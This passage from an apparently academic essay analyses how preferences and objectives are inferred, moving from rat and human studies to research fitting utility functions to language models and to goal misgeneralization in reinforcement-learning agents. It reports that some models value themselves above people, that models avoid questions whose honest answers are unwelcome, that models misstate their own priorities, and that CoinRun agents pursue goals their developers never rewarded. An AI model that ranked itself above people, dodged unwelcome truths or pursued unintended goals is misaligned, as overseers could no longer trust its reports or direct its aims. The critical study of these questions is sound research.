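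If the usual reading of the recordings is right, it supports functionalists like Dietrich and List over Thoma's suggestion that unconscious weighing might lead directly to a choice, with no preference in between. Pesendorfer can dismiss the recordings, as he did the amygdala, since the monkeys would choose the same juices whatever their neurons did. The recordings don't show whether a monkey wants grape juice for its sweetness or its flavour. They don't help to distinguish Ada from Bea either, because the monkey sees its options and gets what it picks, so we have no reason to separate its beliefs from its desires. A scale for juices is also very different from one on which a person could compare two more people learning to read with two more reaching the age of sixty.

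### Wanting without liking

Brain imaging has found activity that correlates with how much people will pay for different foods. Researchers often call this activity a signal of "subjective value", but, as *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains, economists use that phrase for what a person chooses, not for how pleasant she finds it. The psychologist Kent Berridge has shown that choice and pleasantness do not always match.

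Berridge measures how much a rat enjoys a taste by its facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In some rats, he and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons that supply brain regions involved in reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if they hadn't been fed by tube, but they still licked their lips when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. Electrically stimulating another region, the lateral hypothalamus, made rats eat much more, but they showed no sign of liking the food any better.

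In a later experiment, rats learned that a lever appeared before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they backed away from it. Berridge and Mike Robinson then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deficient for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salt it predicted.

Berridge puts this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desire for something one expects to be good. He and Terry Robinson think addictive drugs can make the brain system behind it oversensitive, so that addicts pursue a drug more and more without enjoying it more. An economist who measured a drug's benefit to addicts by what they would give up for it would wrongly conclude that the benefit was growing.

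The experiments also make it risky to infer a desire from pursuit. The rats' nibbling did nothing to bring them salt, and presumably they didn't nibble because they believed it would. Smith ties desire to such beliefs, so even he could deny that this pull was a desire for salt. The rats that stopped eating are a problem for the simplest hedonic theory. They were still disposed to enjoy sugar, so the theory implies that they still wanted it, though they did nothing to get any. This is less of a problem for Smithies, because he ties desire to pleasure in imagining something, and lip-licking measures pleasure in tasting it.

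### The agent inside the shell

If people's choices depend on how a question is asked, and may not match what they enjoy, economists can't promote people's welfare simply by giving them what they choose. Many behavioural economists respond that people have underlying preferences, which their choices sometimes distort. Hausman calls recovering these preferences "preference purification".

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, so someone has to decide whether to put fruit or cream cake there. Sunstein and Thaler want to make customers better off by the customers' own standards, and they treat a decision as bad if a customer wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Under another proposal, a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious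 patient who once gave inconsistent answers to questions about risky treatments would fit a model that includes common psychological biases, remove the biases, and act on the preferences that remain.

Infante and colleagues object that this pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It offers a psychological explanation of the shell but none of the agent's rationality. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man, Joe. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front, and they ask whether SuperReasoner would do the same.

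SuperReasoner knows exactly what each option would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it, and he sees that an option's place on the counter is no reason to value it more. But suppose these considerations don't settle which option is better, all things considered. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and it is hard to name a principle of good reasoning that he would break by giving in. If we insisted that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to pick a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would have no reason to call that ranking Joe's.

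Leonard Savage, whose theorem appeared earlier, found himself in a similar position. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the prizes as Savage later set them out, for one ticket drawn from a hundred:

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
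| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This combination violated his own axioms, because the gambles in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. He decided that his preference for Gamble 4 had been an error, though he still felt its attraction. He could equally have satisfied expected utility theory by keeping that preference and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Since the theory didn't determine which preference he should give up, it's at least doubtful that he had uncovered a preference he held all along.

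Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same product on complicated tariffs, and customers who pay more than they need to would surely rather pay less. In the mug experiment, though, nobody can say whether the $3.12 or the $7.12 valuation is the mistake.

Bernheim replies by doing without true preferences. He separates judgements about what people care about for its own sake from judgements about how to get it, and thinks behavioural economists have found fault only with the second kind. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she wrongly remembers bananas in it. The yellow box actually holds pears, and the red one holds apples. We can set that choice aside without second-guessing her taste in fruit. If the remaining choices conflict, he accepts the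 conflict. He counts one option as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the other when the first is available. So if someone values an object at anywhere from $3 to $5, depending on how we ask, owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her.

Thoma (2021) thinks that this approach, which Bernheim first developed with Antonio Rangel, survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they defer to people's choices. Infante and colleagues call its original criterion "rather unhelpful" because it often leaves options unranked. But a policymaker with a range of $3 to $5 still knows not to charge her $6, and might have to invent a more exact answer.

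Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can use structural rationality as a standard for someone's attitudes without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside that person. This answers the objection about the inner agent, but there may be several ways to make a person's attitudes coherent, as there were in Savage's case. If Joe takes the cream cake because he thinks it is low in fat, we can tell him that it isn't and see what he does. But if he knows all about both desserts and still takes whichever is nearer, there may be no further preference to recover.

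## Whether language models' measured preferences guide what they do

People get bored after enough questions, and they remember their earlier answers. Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, each time with no memory of its previous answers. They have used this to collect longer records of choices than they could get from a person, and have fitted utility functions to those records. It is harder to find out whether such a function is related to what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

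### A utility function from pairs of answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which lets an outcome's appeal vary from one occasion to the next. The fitting works like this:

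1. Ask about a pair of outcomes several times, swapping the order in which they appear, and record how often the model picks each one.
2. Give every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its appeal varies.
3. Assume that the model picks whichever outcome appeals more at the time. It then picks x over y with probability Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
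4. Adjust the averages and variances until these probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible.
5. Use the result to predict answers that played no part in the fitting. The share it gets right is the held-out accuracy.

Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. If the parrot's average were 2, the model should pick it about 98% of the time.

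Differences on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale show which gambles a person would accept, whereas differences on the scale used for language models show how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. A reliable choice doesn't have to reflect a strong preference, since most people would take £11 over £10 every time without caring much about the extra pound.

More capable models gave more decisive and more orderly answers. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular, like the fruit buyer's, in one in four sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate was below 1% for the largest models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report that some models value themselves above people.

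The answers don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as asking for stated preferences, and picking the parrot has no consequences for the model. They also report finding representations of utility inside the models, but an agent can consistently rank options and represent that ranking internally without wanting any of them. A judge at a dog show can rank fifty dogs consistently, and presumably has something in her head that represents the ranking, without wanting to own any of the dogs.

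### Offering models what they prefer

If a model wants the outcomes it ranks highest, it might work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first repeated the pairwise questions with four types of outcome: political policies, and lives saved among people of various religions, people from various countries, and animals of various species. They fitted a utility function for each of the seven models on each type, 28 in all. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889. In the animal set, all seven models ranked saving 60 humans first and saving a single cockroach among the bottom three.

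Some of this accuracy probably comes from easy questions, such as whether to save 1,000 Buddhists or one, which don't require subtle values to answer. Accuracy was highest for religions, where the numbers went up to 1,000, and lowest for policies, which had no numbers attached, though the score for policies was still good at 0.921.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without any information about the outcome attached to either.

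Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other differences between the prompts. The win rates leave out ties:

| Difference between the prompts | Entry counted as winning | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked or disliked outcome | Liked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without urging to try harder | With urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
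| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Plain urging improved the entries in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering outcomes the models liked improved them in none. The judges picked an overall winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison.

The entries show the same contrast. Urging the models made their incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while an outcome they liked added fewer than two words. The effect of a liked outcome didn't grow when the two outcomes differed more in utility, or when the models could reason before writing their essays.

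### What the null result leaves open

Entries written for outcomes the models liked were no better than ordinary ones, and this experiment makes several simple explanations for that unlikely. The models can write better or worse on these tasks, and the judges notice the difference. The models weren't already doing their best, because when urged they wrote entries that easily beat the ordinary ones. They didn't simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor either, because their entries got worse when that sentence described a harmful outcome.

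The data are consistent with a weak incentive that produces an average win rate of 53%, but not with one that produces a rate near the 76.8% for urging. On these tasks, then, the fitted utilities either fail the first working test, that the goal helps to cause what the agent does, or pass it too weakly for the judges to detect.

But someone who wants pandas saved has no reason to write a better essay unless she believes it will save them, and a model might treat the sponsor as fictional. The result for harmful outcomes only partly answers this objection, because a model that has learned to hold back when weapons are mentioned could do so whether or not it believed the sponsor was real.

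Zhou and Ackerman describe models urged to produce the strongest possible essay as motivated, but that urging is also an instruction about what to write. An employee who writes a longer report because her manager asked for a fuller one needn't care any more about the subject. Urging shows how much the models' writing can change, but it doesn't show that wants normally affect it.

There was also no human comparison group. A professional translator who works to the same standard for every client might translate no better for a charity she admires, and that wouldn't show that she doesn't care about the charity.

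Zhou and Ackerman infer that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". This is reasonable if the concern is that models will work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. But a ranking can also affect what a model recommends. If an aid agency asks a model which of two countries should get a vaccine first, the model can apply its ranking directly and do harm without any extra effort.

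Slama and colleagues studied in 2026 when models' preferences predict their later behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the study found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. So a measured preference may predict what a model will advise better than it predicts how well the model will perform tasks.

### Motivation on a scale from 0 to 100

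Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave high scores to tasks such as explaining code and low scores to tasks such as counting to a billion. They gave similar scores when asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88.

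In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out the one they chose. When a model chose the same task both times the pair came up, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average, but when it switched, its ratings of the two tasks hardly differed. Reported motivation was also linked to better work, though less closely, with a correlation of 0.33 between ratings given beforehand and other models' judgements of overall performance.

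The results on choice are good evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but the results on performance are weaker evidence because the tasks differed in difficulty as well as appeal. No model can count to a billion in one answer, for example, so a low rating for that task would coincide with poor completion even if the model had no wants. The ratings also correlated strongly with the models' scores for mastery and lack of fear, which suggests that the ratings partly predict how well the task will go. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

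Nahum and colleagues came closer to that design when they added a sentence to the same task. A promise of $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task. Telling them that the task was probably too hard and that there was no point in trying had the opposite effect, and also made their work worse. Encouraging sentences improved the work of only some models. This fits the null result that Zhou and Ackerman got from offering models outcomes they liked, but not the large effect they got from plain urging. A simple explanation for the discouraging sentence's effect is that a model that follows instructions will put in less effort when told there is no point in trying hard.

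### Making models do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and start on the one they picked. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures to Celsius. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals), and the other three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

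When tedious and non-tedious tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, which a preference for writing less would not explain by itself. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. It increased with general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure could be chance with so few models.

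Avoiding likely mistakes could lead a model to much the same choices as boredom would. Sorting 160 words has a right answer that anyone can check, and a longer list gives the model more chances to go wrong, whereas a joke about what NASA stands for has no wrong answer. More capable models might also be better at foreseeing their mistakes. Offering models tasks that are tedious but very easy to get right could separate the two explanations.

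The second experiment let models choose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. To produce the other 20, Wang and colleagues told models to write about anything they wanted, then had a language model work out questions that might have prompted the results. One of these, written in a deliberately casual style, was about what makes fungi so special. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions, as Wang and colleagues call them, to every kind of question that people had asked on Quora.

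When the models wrote freely, their essays were very similar. A model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. So the result means roughly that models choose to write the sort of thing they already write when left alone. This counts in the result's favour under the third working test, because a tendency from one setting carried over to another. But we can't tell from it whether the models want to write about memory or just tend to produce such text whenever a prompt allows it. The models may also have responded partly to the wording of the questions, since a language model worded all the leisure questions and people worded the others.

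Wang and colleagues also estimated how features of a question affected the models' choices, and reported the results on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 points, which means odds of about six to one against the model choosing it, other things being equal. They call this avoidance covert sycophancy. But a model that wanted to avoid hurting people would also pass over these questions, and so might one that expected to do badly on them.

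In the third experiment, the models chose between pieces of professional work from 44 occupations. They favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. Their choices were less alike here than when they chose between questions. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain many of these preferences, since developers want models that will do tedious work. But the researchers had no versions of the models from before that training, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from.

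### The option that comes first

Some models cared less about what an option was than about where it stood in the prompt. Wang and colleagues estimated this separately from the appeal of the options. Converted from Elo points, their figures give these odds when a model finds two options equally attractive:

| Model | Choosing a question | Choosing professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 to 1 for the first | 257 to 1 for the first |
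| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 to 1 for the second | 40 to 1 for the second |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 to 1 for the second | 1.2 to 1 for the first |
| GPT 5.4 | 1.4 to 1 for the second | 1.6 to 1 for the second |

A strong position bias can by itself make a model's measured preferences circular. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and a researcher offers it x before y, then y before z, then z before x. It picks x over y, y over z and z over x, although it may have no preference among them.

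Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences over questions, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was still −0.60 without the models with the strongest position biases, though by another measure of correlation the trend could then have been due to chance. For preferences over professional work, the correlation without these models was only −0.25, which is no real evidence of a trend. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they consider circular preferences incoherent whatever causes them.

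Whether a model with position bias chooses consistently depends on how we describe the options. Eve's orders became consistent once we described the dishes by their place on the menu, and the model's choices become consistent when we describe the tasks by their position. But this consistency is no evidence of which tasks it prefers, so anyone interested in what a model wants has good reason to remove position bias. Mazeika's method roughly does this by swapping the order of the options. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time, and the researcher records indifference.

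### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Researchers disagree about which of these experiments reveal preferences and which only collect statements. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) counted a model's answer about a general principle as a stated preference and its choices in particular cases as revealed ones. They asked GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it said yes. When they then told it that it was controlling a car about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve if that would kill one other person, but not if it would kill two.

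Across 23 such principles, they measured how much the probability of following the favoured principle changed between the general question and the particular cases. The average change was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so it rarely stated a preference that could be compared with its choices in the particular cases.

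Wang and colleagues object that steering an imaginary car reveals nothing, since the model had no reason to think it faced an actual choice. On their view, both halves of the comparison are stated preferences. This seems right if a preference counts as stated when nothing follows from the answer. Some of the general questions didn't ask for a preference at all. One asked whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, while another prompt told the model to choose a partner as "Peter" or as "Kate". A model can think that most people care about looks and choose differently itself without inconsistency.

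Gu and colleagues' finding is useful whatever we call the two kinds of answer. GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate, but it explained its choice for Kate in terms of compatibility and didn't mention her sex, which had changed the choice.

Wang and colleagues compare their method to the way economists pay participants for their choices. Choi and colleagues could assume that their Dutch participants wanted money. A model that picks the shorter list has less sorting to do, but we can't assume it cares about this, because that's what the experiment is supposed to find out. Having to carry out the task is an improvement because it ties the model's answer to more of its behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that anything is at stake for the model.

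### The costs behind a diagnosis

Medical decisions offer another way to infer what a model values, because they involve different kinds of error. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

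As with Romeo, the choices mean little without the beliefs behind them, so Yamin and colleagues asked separately how likely each patient was to be ill. They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. These are the expected costs at three probabilities of illness:

| Probability of illness | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest |
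|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

A model with these costs rules the illness out below a probability of 0.125, diagnoses it above 0.5 and defers in between. We can therefore infer the ratios between the costs from the probabilities at which the model switches. Real decisions don't switch at exact probabilities, so Yamin and colleagues assumed that the model chooses options with lower expected costs more often, much like the noisy rationality assumed in inverse reinforcement learning.

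They then checked how often each model had chosen the option that was cheapest given its beliefs and a set of costs. The first column below uses the costs that the model gave when asked about them in general. The others use costs fitted to its decisions under three kinds of prompt:

| Model | Costs it reported | Ordinary prompt | Prompt including its own probability | Prompt saying which costs to use |
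|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |

With an ordinary prompt, the fitted costs explain most decisions but by no means all. Some of this agreement is weak evidence, because the models deferred almost every time in some settings, and always deferring is consistent with any low enough cost of deferring. In those settings the test is hard to fail, as it was with the two budgets for tea and coffee.

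The models described their own priorities inaccurately, typically exaggerating how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues fitted their own estimates of how the models weighed the two errors to the decisions, so those estimates were bound to do well in a comparison with the models' descriptions. But the gap of 58 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is too large for that to explain. The model may have been describing what a careful doctor would say.

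Telling the models which costs to use only partly worked. The costs fitted to their decisions usually moved towards the ones in the prompt, but they often stopped short or overshot, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. The 77.3% for GPT-5 with high reasoning therefore measures how well its decisions fitted some set of costs, not how often it followed its instructions.

Adding a probability to the prompt made the models defer less, which raised the fitted cost of deferring. It should have changed only the model's beliefs, or nothing at all if the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. When Yamin and colleagues assumed that correct probabilities would change the models' beliefs but not their costs, their predictions of how much the decisions would improve had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they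 also used the costs fitted to the new decisions, though those predictions had the advantage of using the decisions they were meant to explain.

So the costs describe a model's decisions under one prompt fairly well, but they change when the prompt does, much like what happened in the mug experiment. That makes them poor candidates for a standing goal by the third working test.

The method depends on the models reporting their beliefs accurately. The fitted costs barely changed when Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the reported probabilities, asked for the probabilities in other ways, or averaged repeated answers. These checks address noise in the reports, but the fitted costs could still be wrong if a model's decisions depended on probabilities that differed systematically from the ones it reported, as Bea's differed from Ada's.

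### From questionnaires to games and shops

Other experiments in 2026 also found that models' preferences shift with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard questionnaires on social preferences with the same models' choices in strategic games. It reports that the models appear more concerned about their partner's payoff in the questionnaires than in the games. Every model also gave the environment a high weight in the questionnaires and a much lower one in the games. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both.

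A mentalist could say that the models have one set of preferences but play the games badly. We would then need a separate account of their mistakes before we could infer their preferences from their moves. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the same problem about people.

Small changes in wording affect what models choose, even within one kind of choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose whether to buy a premium product. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. Presenting the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest. People's choices shift in the same direction, so this sensitivity doesn't prove that models have no preferences. But a utility function fitted to choices made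 under only one wording would partly reflect that wording.

### Models still to test

Wang and colleagues mention that Anthropic reports tests of its models' preferences between tasks in the system cards (accounts of a model's abilities and safety) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. They point out that these tests cover only Anthropic's models and only five features of a task: how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it involves.

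The most capable models Wang's team tested, by the index it used, were GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and Nahum and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues used older models. None of the four teams tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

Several of the effects grew with capability. If more capable models have more orderly preferences and avoid tedious work more, they may also start to work harder for outcomes they rank highly. We can't tell whether that happens from the seven models that wrote essays for imaginary sponsors. Repeating the experiment on a stronger model would be straightforward, provided that urging it to try harder still improves its work and that it takes the competition seriously.

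## What it takes for an artificial agent to have an objective

Psychologists have to infer what a person wants, but an AI system's objective seems easier to identify because engineers often write it themselves. In reinforcement learning, this objective is a reward function. A training program runs the system many times and adjusts its network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Other kinds of training use a loss, a measure of error that the program adjusts the network to reduce.

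An artificial agent's "objective" can mean the reward used to train it, a utility function that researchers fit to its behaviour after training, or a state it might contain that represents some outcome and steers its behaviour towards it. A mentalist would look for the third. Researchers have done the second with language models' answers about parrots and kayaks. The reward belongs to the training program, and the finished system can usually run without anyone calculating it. The fitted utility function is an observer's description, so only a represented goal could steer the system's behaviour while it is running.

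### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level, and no points for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going for the end of the level earned the same reward. The agent became good at getting there. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

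The reward function was never at fault, since it only ever gave points for the coin. But during training, an agent pursuing the coin, one heading for the wall and one that just moved right would all have scored the same. New levels could tell them apart:

| What the agent might be pursuing | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin somewhere else | End wall that it can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
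| The wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Moving right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Carries on through the wall |

The agent reached a wall 114 times and went through it every time. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new setting still acts competently but seems to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.

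A success rate can make an agent appear to have an objective that it lacks. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, rather than because it had any interest in coins. It also got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

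Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. So levels that separate the coin from the right-hand end help an observer find out what the agent is pursuing and, when used in training, help teach it to pursue the coin.

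### Looking for the goal inside

Langosco's training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates do not clearly show which goal the system represented, because they matched neither the reward, which was for coins, nor the actor's behavior. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. When the end wall was passable, the estimates peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

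The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the actor doesn't use them when it plays. They therefore fail the first working test, that the goal helps to cause the choice. It would be a mistake to infer the agent's goal from them just because engineers call them values.

In another experiment, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. If the agent wanted keys at all, it wanted them for more than opening chests.

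Sometimes the reward doesn't determine what an agent ought to do in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The developers could have intended the goal to be either the colour or the shape, because both fit every reward they had given.

It isn't clear that moving right counts as a goal either. A habit of pressing the right-hand button would produce much the same behavior, although the CoinRun agent also had to time its jumps and avoid enemies. Testing the agent on a level where it must first go a long way left to reach the right-hand end would help distinguish a goal from a habit.

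### Any behaviour maximises something

Every system maximises some utility function if whole histories can count as outcomes, so showing that a system maximises one does not show that it has an objective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 against people who thought theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's showed that advanced AI systems would pursue goals.

Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let u be 1 for any history in which the robot twitches at every moment, and 0 for every other history. The robot maximises u by twitching. We can construct such a function for any other system by assigning 1 to the histories in which it always does what it would in fact do and 0 to the rest, much like the function that assigned 1 to whatever someone took from each menu. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes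 that no observed behaviour can show an agent to be incoherent, because the agent could always have a utility function that ranks what happened above everything else.

Shah argues that a system can maximise some utility function without having a goal, since even a system that only twitches maximises one, and twitching is hardly the pursuit of a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

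Training could supply a connection of this kind. Developers mostly reward results, such as a program that passes its tests. An agent that kept trading apples for bananas and back again would waste time and earn less reward, even though someone could write down a utility function that it maximised, so training would tend to remove this behaviour. This argument is reasonable, but the theorems don't supply its premise about what developers reward. CoinRun also shows that an agent trained on results may pursue results other than those its developers rewarded.

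People who worry about the risks of AI can also define wanting in a way that excludes the twitching robot. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online notes to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. It needn't have anything like human feelings. This standard is still about behaviour, but it is much harder to meet than maximising some utility function.

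### Agents and devices

Several computer scientists have tried to make this kind of definition exact. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's intentional stance. They describe a system either as a device, by specifying its output for each input, or as an agent, by specifying what it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from the system's behaviour, the probability that it is an agent rather than a device.

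Suppose something moves 15 steps through a maze of 100 squares, taking the only shortest route to its final square. If it is a device with a fixed rule for each square that sends it up, down, left or right, and all such rules are equally likely, the chance of this path is one in 4 to the power 15, or about one in a billion. If it is an agent that takes the shortest route to a goal square, and every square is equally likely to be its goal, the chance is about one in a hundred. Unless we had very strong reasons to expect a device, we should conclude that it is an agent.

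Langosco and colleagues applied this method to paths on a grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent both to a policy that found the goal wherever it was and to one that reliably went to where the goal had been during training. A policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere got 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from merely failing.

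Orseau and colleagues' method is hard to use on anything complicated, because someone has to decide in advance how likely each possible goal is, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reports that they tested it only on small grids. That paper describes experiments in more complex environments and also considers a policy's internal workings.

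In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues object that the method has trouble in simple settings with few possible behaviours, presumably because naming a goal is then hardly shorter than listing the system's behaviours. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If we rearrange a maze so that the left-hand path leads to the cheese, a mouse will learn to go left. The marble that rolls downhill whatever is at the bottom is not an agent by this definition, and neither is the twitching robot, which would twitch whatever the result.

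This criterion gives a less obvious answer for the CoinRun agent. If someone reversed the game's controls, the trained network would probably keep pressing the button that used to move it right. But if they retrained it with the controls reversed, it would learn to press the other one. Whether the system adapts depends on whether we count the training program as part of it.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

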